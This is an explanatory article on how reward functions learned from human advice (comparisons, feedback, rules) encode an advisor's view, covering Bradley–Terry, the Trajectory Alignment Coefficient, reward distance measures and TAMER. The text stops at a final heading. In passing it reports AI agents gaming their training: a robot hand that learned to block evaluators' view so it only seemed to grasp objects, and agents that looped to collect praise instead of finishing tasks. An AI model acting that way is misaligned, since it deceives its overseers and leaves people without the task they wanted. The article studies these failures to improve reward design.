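# How reward functions learned from advice encode an advisor's view of a task

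## What does it mean for a reward function to encode an advisor's view?

Reward learning from advice is a family of machine learning methods in which a person, the advisor, teaches a computer agent by commenting on its behaviour, giving it rules or comparing its attempts. The advisor knows what the task should achieve but need not know how the training works. A learning algorithm turns the advice into a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the agent trains to collect as much reward as it can. The advisor's view of the task is an ordering of possible behaviours from better to worse, including the trade-offs and the things to avoid.

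Methods for learning reward functions from advice exist because people find it hard to choose the numbers themselves. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) gives the example of medical decision support, where a designer would have to assign a numerical penalty to a patient's death and so decide how many cured colds could outweigh it. The paper notes that, under reasonable assumptions, some reward function captures exactly the task a user has in mind, but the user can't realistically be expected to know it. Even experts commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026). In applied projects, two people often share the work. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a domain expert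 who understands the task but not the algorithms, and a practitioner who has to turn the expert's wishes into a reward function.

### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it) and takes an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which may be negative. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A complete sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, written τ.

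The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ₊₁

At γ = 1, a reward counts the same no matter when it comes. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy might produce.

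Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe an agent on a grid that receives −1 for every move until it reaches a goal square. Without discounting, its return is minus the number of moves, so the policy with the highest expected return is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest moves on average. Anyone can work out the task from this reward function, which is unusual.

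### Kinds of advice

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines advice as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate "without executing the task". This separates advice from demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task. The survey then divides advice by whether its meaning depends on when the advisor gives it.

General advice is given before learning starts and is self-contained. It can be a constraint on the task or an instruction, which may be an if–then rule or a whole plan of action. The earliest advice-taking program, built in 1981, received its concepts and rules for a card game as expressions in the programming language LISP.

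Contextual advice depends on the state in which it is given. An agent can't use "not that way", for example, unless it knows which way the advisor means. Contextual advice is called guidance when it comes before an action and feedback when it comes after. Guidance suggests one or a few actions. Evaluative feedback rates what the agent did, for example with a number between −1 and 1, a button press or a "Good!", while corrective feedback also tells the agent what it should have done. Najar and Chetouani also class comparisons between trajectories as evaluative feedback.

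The learner has to interpret advice before using it. The advice can then change the reward function, the learner's estimates of future return, the policy, or just the current decision. Changes to the reward function have the broadest effect because the estimates and the policy both derive from it.

Two pieces of advice can convey different amounts of the same advisor's view. Benavent and Zanuttini treat advice as a condition that narrows down the set of possible reward functions. In their example, a driver is going from City A to City B, and the navigation device picks road X because it is shorter. The driver prefers road Y, which overlooks a canyon. If the driver says only "from A take Y", the device will take Y and switch back to X as soon as it can, because many reward functions that fit the advice place no value on the canyon. If the driver also gives the reason, the device can infer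 something about how much the canyon view is worth and may stay on Y until the canyon.

### A reward function as a ranking

A reward function and a discount factor together determine the return of every trajectory from a given starting point. These returns rank the trajectories, and expected returns rank gambles, which are probability distributions over trajectories. We can then compare this ranking with the advisor's.

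Muslimani and colleagues work through a driving example that also appears in Knox's slides. A car can arrive safely, for a return of 10; stay parked, for 0; or crash, for −50. So far the order looks sensible. Now take a drive with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected return is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

Since 4 is more than 0, the reward function ranks this drive above leaving the car where it is. An advisor would probably disagree, because hardly anyone would get into a car that crashes one time in ten. Knox marks the result as a mismatch with the human ordering.

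The reward function ranks the three certain outcomes correctly, but the distances between them are wrong. Solving 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0 gives a break-even point of p = 5/6, so this reward function makes driving the better choice whenever the risk of a crash is below about 17%. For an advisor willing to accept one crash in 10,000 drives, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 instead of 50.

The ranking also depends on the discount factor. Suppose the safe arrival earns its 10 at t = 100 and the crash its −50 at t = 50, with no other rewards. At γ = 1 the gamble is still worth 4, but at γ = 0.98 it is worth about −0.6, so the parked car ranks higher. A reward function therefore has a definite ranking only together with its discount factor.

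Published research contains mistakes of this kind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated such returns for nine hand-written reward functions. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. For example, if a reward function gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, four stretches followed by a crash add up to 3, while staying parked adds up to 0. The other two reward functions ranked the outcomes correctly but got the differences in return wrong. None of the nine required driving safer than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, although one came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

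A reward function encodes an advisor's view faithfully when its ranking matches the advisor's. Whether they match can depend on what is being ranked. Shi and Knox call a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories, and returns of 10, 0 and −50 would pass that test on the three certain outcomes above. In Knox's slides, the rankings must match over distributions of outcomes, and the same numbers fail. The stricter version seems right for any task that involves chance. Agreement can also be partial, and Muslimani and colleagues score it from −1 to 1 with their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The numbers need not correspond to anything in the advisor's head, since returns of 100, 0 and −500 give the same ranking as 10, 0 and −50.

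Some views have no faithful encoding. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express a person's preferences only if those preferences meet certain conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and their preferences must not go in circles. Mixing both gambles with the same third one must leave their order unchanged. Putting the same step before two possible futures must scale the gap between them by that step's discount.

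The remaining condition, continuity, requires a break-even point like the 5/6 above. Many people would say their preferences violate it. An advisor who would rather arrive than stay parked, but who refuses any chance of a crash, however small, has no break-even point. No finite crash penalty reproduces that ranking, and a large one can only approximate it.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

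Advisors can rarely write out a ranking, but they can usually say which of two attempts they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built a system that learns from such comparisons. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. They could pick one, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the system dropped the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Meanwhile, one neural network learned a reward function from the answers, and another learned a policy from that reward function. The policy's behaviour supplied the next clips.

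To get from choices to rewards, the system needs an assumption about how the choices come about. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The probability that the advisor prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

where G is the plain sum of rewards over the clip, without discounting. Only the difference in return counts. Equal returns predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that the advisor picks the better clip 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. The learner applies the formula in reverse and adjusts the reward function until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

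So the model infers strength of preference from how consistently the advisor chooses, which lets yes-or-no answers supply the distances needed in the driving example. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ranking, but it turns a 73% choice into a near-certain one. An advisor who cares little but answers consistently may therefore be indistinguishable from one who cares a great deal. Christiano and colleagues also had to allow for mistakes that people make even when the better clip is obvious. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

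The Bradley–Terry model remains the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method chatbot developers adopted for fine-tuning their models. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use it but call it limiting. When a language model supplies the comparisons, they switch to a version without noise, in which the clip with the higher return is always preferred. Each answer then reveals only which return is larger, and the learner has to choose its pairs well to work out how far apart the returns are.

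### From view to policy

An advisor's view of a task shapes an agent's behavior in three steps: the advisor gives advice based on that view, the learner fits a reward function to the advice, and the agent learns a policy from the reward function. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF in much the same way and catalogues failures at every stage. One example for each step will show how meaning can change.

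Advice can fail to match an advisor's view of a task because advisors judge only what they can see. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The people knew what they wanted, and their approval was sincere. But the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards it, and they could not tell the difference because they were working from flat images of a three-dimensional scene.

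In the earlier grid, where each move has a reward of −1, a clip of three moves towards the goal and a clip of three moves away from it both sum to −3. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, while most people would surely pick the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people respond to regret, meaning how far a clip departs from the best available decisions, and reports that regret predicts real people's choices better than summed reward does. A learner that assumes summed reward can fit the preference for the first clip by assigning extra reward to each move towards the goal, which the advisor never intended.

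*From reward to policy.* An agent trains in a limited range of situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that earned reward only for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

### A wrong reward, or a failure to learn the right one

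The driving rewards were wrong, because an agent that optimised them perfectly would do things no advisor wants. In the coin case, the reward was right but the agent learned something else from it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this second problem from both faulty specification and ordinary incompetence. In one of its experiments, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. The same correct reward function applied in training and in two later tests. In the first test, the bot was replaced with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. In the second, the agent's view was turned upside down, and it got stuck.

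This distinction determines what needs to be fixed. In another of their tests, an agent gained 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields long after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes stopped this behavior without any change to the reward.

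To check whether a reward function is causing unwanted behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains the behaviour, changing it just enough to remove the unwanted part, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. If it has the lower return, the reward function ranks that pair correctly and the learning is the more likely cause, though the reward function may still rank other pairs wrongly. The check needs only the reward function and the two trajectories. Yet of the eight driving papers they studied in detail whose rewards included hints about how to drive, only three reported returns. For the rest, a reader who sees frequent collisions has little way of telling whether the agent failed to optimise its reward or succeeded.

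## How can one measure whether a reward agrees with its advisor?

People usually check a reward function by training an agent on it and watching the result. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of a trained policy. Knox's slides report a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, repeatedly training an agent, watching it and adjusting the numbers in the reward function.

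Testing a reward function by training an agent on it is slow, because each adjustment means training again. It also doesn't show whether bad behaviour comes from the reward function or from the agent's learning.

An agent can also behave well in training when its learned reward function is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. In training the agent goes to A, so nobody notices the error. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

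Gleave and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated maze. They used a method that learns a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy alongside it. The policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward, with an average return of about −5. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward function averaged only around −30. Anyone who had watched only the first policy would probably have approved the reward function.

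### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The alternative is to compare the rankings directly, without training anything. For the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), an advisor ranks a small set of trajectories or gambles, and the expected returns under the reward function rank the same set. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With P concordant pairs, Q discordant pairs and no ties,

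TAC = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

The score is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair is reversed and 0 if half agree. A score of 0.67 means the rankings agree on 83% of pairs.

Ties need a correction, which Muslimani and colleagues take from Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation from 1945:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Here X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ those that tie only for the advisor. The first bracket is therefore the number of pairs the advisor orders, and the second is the number the reward function orders. Suppose an advisor ranks four trajectories A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward function gives A a return of 1 and the others 0. The three pairs that include A are concordant and the other three tie under the reward function, so TAC = 3/√(6 × 3) ≈ 0.71. A reward function that gives every trajectory the same return has no score,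 because the formula becomes 0/0.

Suppose an advisor ranks four trajectories A, B, C, D, from best to worst. One reward function ranks them A, C, B, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Each reverses one of the six pairs, so both score (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. However, an agent that optimises the first will still aim for A, as the advisor wants, while an agent that optimises the second will aim for B.

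TAC weights every pair equally, but an agent looks for the best behaviour it can find, so a mistake at the top of the ranking usually matters most. Adding trajectories makes such a mistake harder to see in the score. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, and a reward function that swaps only the top two scores 64/66, or 0.97.

Which available option ranks highest also depends on what the agent can do. In the driving example, the reward function wrongly ranks the 90% gamble above staying parked, and Muslimani and colleagues calculate a TAC of 0.67. This swap is in the middle of the ranking, so it does no harm if the car can be certain of arriving. But if the best available driving crashes one time in ten, the car will set off when the advisor would prefer it to stay parked.

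Counting the lower pairs can still be useful. An agent that learns while doing its task spends much of its time well below its best, and its performance then depends on whether the reward function separates poor behaviour from worse. But I would treat the score as a summary and look at the discordant pairs before trusting it.

TAC can be computed without knowing the true reward function, and it works with partial rankings, in which the advisor has compared only some pairs. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change TAC. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

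Advisors can't rank thousands of trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how closely scores from a small set match those from a set of 1,200. They scored 54 reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty task, a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. The average rank correlation with the scores from the full set was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Each set mixed poor, middling and good behaviour, and a set without that variety could easily miss a fault in a reward function.

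### Two studies with practitioners

In their 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the same task, aiming to match a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. For some choices, participants saw only the reward functions. For others, they also saw TAC scores, or the scores and a plot showing where the two rankings differed.

| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
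|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward function | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Without TAC, 55% of participants chose no better than chance. In a final vote, 82% said one of the two TAC conditions gave them the most useful information. Choices took roughly half as long with TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the timings exclude the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

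Most of the choices were fairly easy because the two reward functions performed very differently. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward function averaged fewer than two of 200 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people tell a working reward function from a broken one.

The researchers also simulated the expert, ranking the trajectories by the task's own score, and then used the same score to decide which reward function was better. The expert's stated preferences therefore matched its actual ones, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that TAC can mislead when the two differ.

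Writing a reward function is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights, for things such as distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing, in Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. A co-author played the domain expert and picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs, 15 of which were shown to participants.

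After each change of weights, all participants saw the return of both clips in every pair. Six also saw the TAC score, while the other five, the control group, did not. The control group could have counted the agreements on their own, so the study tested the value of having the count done for them.

Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of test runs in the TAC group and 20% in the control group. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

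I think this evidence is encouraging but weak, because the groups are so small that one person can change the result. Four of the five control participants produced agents that never landed on the pad, while the fifth person's agents landed 99% of the time. If one more participant's agents had landed that often, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.13.

The TAC group also reported a lower workload than the control group, 2.8 versus 4.1 on the seven-point scale. They still changed their weights 44 times on average, versus 50 for the control group.

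Having an author as the expert doesn't obviously favour either group, since both worked from the same preferences. But it means the study provides little evidence about advisors who don't know how reward functions work, the people TAC is meant to serve.

In the individual results, TAC tracks success only loosely. Agents trained with one control participant's weights never landed on the pad, even though those weights had a TAC of 0.68. The game's default reward function has a TAC of only 0.62, but its agents landed there every time. This may be partly because the expert also compared failures, preferring a quick crash to a long hover followed by a crash. TAC gives such a comparison the same weight as one between a landing and a crash.

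### Training a reward function to raise its TAC

Since adjusting weights by hand remained laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward functions to maximise TAC. They could not use TAC itself. Learning algorithms work by small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of concordant pairs exactly as it was. Their Soft-TAC loss replaces the count with a smooth curve:

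Loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

The label y is 1 if the advisor preferred clip A and −1 if they preferred clip B. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep it is. As α grows, the curve approaches a step and the average approaches TAC, ignoring ties.

Reward learning normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a reward function when the Bradley–Terry model gives the advisor's choice a low probability. If the current reward function scores the rejected clip 10 higher than the chosen one, the cross-entropy loss for that pair is about 10, and it keeps growing with the gap. The Soft-TAC loss, at α = 1, is almost exactly 2, its maximum. The curve is flat there, so the pair has hardly any influence on the next update to the reward function.

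A label that strongly contradicts the rest therefore loses its influence. This helps if the advisor pressed the wrong button, but the learner will probably also ignore a label that records a rare but genuine exception.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, random labelling mistakes don't change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC. The argument is short. For any pair, the losses under the two possible labels add up to 2. If L is the loss under the correct label and the advisor gives the wrong one with probability η, the expected loss is

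(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

As long as the advisor's error rate η is below one half, a reward function that makes L zero on every pair also minimises the expected loss when the advisor's mistakes are included. The error rate may differ between pairs, so the result also holds for advisors who make more mistakes on close comparisons.

The theorem rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

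- Some reward function within the learner's reach must agree with the advisor's true preferences on every pair. Otherwise the learner has to sacrifice some pairs for others, and because the factor 1 − 2η varies, mistakes can change which ones it sacrifices.
- The advisor must be right more often than wrong on every pair. The people who approved the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the object were consistently wrong about a whole class of clips, which the theorem doesn't cover.
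- The proof lets α go to infinity, while the experiments used α = 1.

In most of the experiments, Soft-TAC was no worse than cross-entropy, but it was not clearly better. In Lunar Lander, it landed 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.29). Neither were the differences in two simulated robot tasks.

The clearest gain came in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. To teach fast driving, the researchers used 1,429 preferences generated automatically from lap times, without human judgement. They learned only one of the reward function's weights, the one for progress along the track. The learned weight was about 0.5 with cross-entropy and about 7 with Soft-TAC. Over 552 cars, the best laps averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward function.

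The two learned reward functions had almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965, even though their weights differed about fifteenfold. That difference changed how much progress counted relative to everything else in the reward, but it barely affected how well the reward functions agreed with the preference pairs.

The researchers also had people rank races from most aggressive to most timid, and learned weights for overtaking and collisions from those rankings. Agents trained with Soft-TAC for aggression averaged 24 collisions, compared with one for those trained for timidity. The styles clearly differed, but most of the timid reward functions scored −0.27 on TAC, which means they disagreed with the human ranking on more pairs of races than they agreed on.

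The learner could change only two weights and could not make either negative. Probably no reward function it could learn matched the ranking, in which case the theorem's first assumption failed. The agents still drove timidly, which is another reason not to use TAC to predict behaviour.

### Distances from a known reward function

To test a learning algorithm, researchers often write a reward function, generate advice from it, and check how close the reward function learned from that advice is to the original. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, because two reward functions that rank policies the same way can differ greatly in scale. Conversely, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, a tiny reward and the same reward with its sign reversed are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

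Three distance measures deal with this by first removing differences that don't matter. The earliest is EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues. It transforms both reward functions so that any potential-based shaping cancels out. It then takes the correlation ρ between the transformed rewards over a chosen sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1.

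EPIC ignores how the environment works. Its transformation averages over steps between arbitrary states, including physically impossible steps. This is deliberate, because a step that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is used. But a learned reward function has not been trained on impossible steps, so its values there may be meaningless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues therefore proposed DARD in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). It averages over steps that the environment allows.

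STARC also uses the environment's rules, which lets it ignore one more kind of difference between reward functions. Suppose a car that takes an icy road skids one time in ten. A reward of −10 for each skid and a reward of −1 for taking the road have the same expected value, so they give every policy the same expected return. STARC treats them as equal, but EPIC doesn't. If someone salts the road, the skids stop and the two reward functions no longer agree. So STARC seems the better choice for a fixed environment, and EPIC for one that may change.

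STARC depends on the environment, but this lets it give a distance of 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on regret, the true return lost by following the wrong reward function. They tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, compared with 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC.

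*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of the distance that runs from 0, when two reward functions rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions fall well between these values, where the two orders are unrelated, so a middling distance does not mean that the reward functions half agree.

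Estimated distances can also be far from the true values. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is 0. They estimated 1.71 for a reward function with its sign reversed, so the estimates still ranked the candidates correctly.

All of these measures depend on which steps the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except around a single out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The EPIC distance between the two was only 0.017 when they sampled steps from an agent moving at random, but 0.40 when they used a mixture of random and expert movement. Agents trained on Mirage did far worse than those trained on the true reward, with a return of about −30 against −5. TAC has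 the same weakness, because advisors judge only the trajectories they are shown.

The larger obstacle is that an advisor's true reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods and putting more trust in those that cluster together. This would expose errors specific to one method, but not errors common to all of them.

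### Pass-or-fail tests

Knox and MacGlashan's *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (2024) describes tests based on a few comparisons that no reasonable advisor would dispute, like the earlier one between a parked car and a crashed one. The tests need neither a true reward function nor a full ranking. A reward function fails if it gives the worse outcome a higher return.

Knox's slides extend the idea to risk by converting the break-even point into kilometres per collision, which an advisor can compare with accident statistics for human drivers.

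One can also check the discount factor. For a car that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps only 10% of its value. The penalty for a crash a minute away keeps about 0.2%, so even a large penalty may have little effect on what the car does now.

The slides also include a warning about learning algorithms that clip large rewards. Suppose the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a drive with slightly better than even odds of arriving ranks above staying parked. The agent would then be optimising a reward function that fails the risk test, even though the function as written would pass.

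By design, these tests reject a reward function for a single indisputable error, however many other pairs it gets right. In the four-trajectory example, a test of A against B would reject the ranking B, A, C, D, while TAC gives it 0.67. But a bare "fail" doesn't help someone adjusting eight weights see whether the last change was an improvement, which is why Muslimani and colleagues wanted a graded score. A pass also shows agreement only on the comparisons that someone thought to test.

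## Is an advisor's praise or criticism a reward?

One of the simplest ways to advise an agent is to watch it and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". The learner usually records these as +1 and −1, which makes them look like rewards. But a person who presses "good" may mean that the move was right, or that it was better than what the agent usually does. They probably don't mean that the agent should collect as many "good" presses as it can. Each interpretation leads to a different learning method, so the same key presses can produce very different behaviour.

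### Adding up the praise

Suppose an advisor is teaching a robot to go through a door three steps away. The advisor gives +0.5 for each acceptable step and +1 for the step through the door, which ends the task. If the learner treats these numbers as rewards with γ = 0.95, going straight to the door has a return of

0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95² × 1 ≈ 1.9

Pacing back and forth on acceptable ground forever has a return of

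0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10

The best policy is therefore to stay away from the door. A bigger prize at the door changes this only if it is worth more than 10, which is twenty times the praise for an ordinary step. At γ = 0.99 it would have to be worth more than 50, and at γ = 1 no finite prize is enough. The advisor's praise was sensible at every step, but it stops once the agent goes through the door.

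*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns more reward than punishment. Such loops are likely because people praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and 45 of them gave more positive reward than negative. The other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

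Knox and Stone trained new agents on the reward functions learned from the 19 hill-car trainers, using different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 reward functions led to the worst possible result, with the car never reaching the top within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 led to the same result. Yet in all 19 cases the agents at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward than those at γ = 0, so the agents had learned well and the fault was in the reward functions.

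Those trainers had given their feedback to agents that maximized only immediate reward, so the trainers had no reason to avoid positive circuits. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online trained a simulated robot in a 30-cell grid, and this time the robot used the same discount factor during training. Robots with higher discount factors reached the goal less often. Some trainers adapted, and at discount factors of 0.99 and above, most punished more than they rewarded. But 35 of the 42 learned reward functions still contained a positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who mostly punished.

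Making all feedback negative would remove the loops, but Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every way the task can end is good. A robot that loses reward with every step will try to end the task as quickly as possible, even by falling down the stairs.

### TAMER

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids positive circuits by predicting the advisor's feedback and ignoring the future. It works in three steps:

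- People take time to react, so TAMER spreads each key press over the recent actions it probably refers to. In the grid experiments, a press applied to whatever the robot was doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier.
- A statistical model learns to predict how much feedback the advisor would give for each action in each state. Recent feedback counts for more, since the advisor's standards may change during training.
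- The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

This is the same as maximising reward with γ = 0. Next to the door in the example, the robot compares +1 for going through with +0.5 for turning back, and goes through. With these numbers, any discount factor below 0.5 gives the same result. Further from the door, TAMER works only if the advisor rates a step towards the door above a step away from it. If both earn 0.5, the robot has no reason to choose the step towards the door.

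Most earlier systems that learned from human reward also had short horizons, typically with γ between 0.7 and 0.9. Knox and Stone first pointed out this pattern, and positive circuits are a good reason for it.

TAMER's disadvantage is that its predictions of what the advisor will say about each action don't describe the goal. The advisor has to teach every turn of the route, and if something blocks the route, the agent can't work out another one.

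Knox and Stone also kept the long horizon and changed the task. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start and continued to collect reward, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. With this change, the robots at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success in an experiment with 107 participants.

Of the 19 robots that learned the task at γ = 0.99, 18 could also reach the goal from all ten cells off the usual path. When Knox and Stone blocked the path two cells before the goal, 9 of the 19 found a way round. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower discount factors. Some of the robots may have seen more of the grid during training, which would explain part of the difference in the test from off-path cells.

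So the advisor's feedback can convey a goal, at least in a small grid. These robots recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. When the robots planned only from their current position, the median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that the positive bias is again the cause. Unvisited cells start with a value of zero, so a robot that has received mostly praise tends to return to cells it has already visited.

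### Praise as a message

Adding up the feedback fails because it treats praise as valuable to the agent. An agent can instead treat praise as information about what the advisor wants. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which view is closer to how people teach in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

A learner that treats feedback as information starts with a set of policies the advisor might have in mind, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

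P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback₁ | step₁, policy) × P(feedback₂ | step₂, policy) × …

An advisor is likely to praise a step that matches their intended policy and punish one that doesn't. Repeated praise for the same step makes the learner more certain that the step is right, but it doesn't make the step more valuable, so the learner gains nothing by looping back to repeat it.

The experiments used a simulated garden of nine tiles. A path led up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, and the other four tiles were flower beds. Participants had to teach a dog to reach the house by the path. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

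Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit, a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero. One loop went up the path, along the top and back through the flower beds, and its six steps earned an average total of +1.20. To check whether praise makes up for scolding, the researchers asked participants what the dog would think, and 25 of the 39 said that it would prefer two scoldings and two praises to no feedback.

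Since each dog took only one step, participants may not have noticed that they were creating loops. But in three further experiments, 540 people taught learners that responded to their feedback. The learners were dogs in two experiments and a four-year-old boy in the third. Some learners maximised reward and others inferred the intended policy. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the learners that inferred the policy consistently completed the task.

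The reward-maximising learners walked up and down the path collecting praise, and participants kept praising them. Ho and colleagues found no sign that participants reduced their rewards for these learners more than for the others. Simulated teachers who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished wrong turns succeeded with every type of learner, so the task was teachable.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. Their experiments don't completely settle what people intend, because someone who meant to provide incentives but planned them badly would produce the same loops. *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, provides some separate support by showing that people expect a punishment that communicates without imposing a loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. The distinction matters less for designing a learner,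 because adding up the feedback fails in either case.

What people are communicating is less clear. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the model assumes. Another 16 mostly rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. They seem to have meant that walking on the path was allowed, not that the step was correct. TAMER would also misinterpret this feedback, since it would predict praise for walking away from the house.

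### What kind of learner do people expect?

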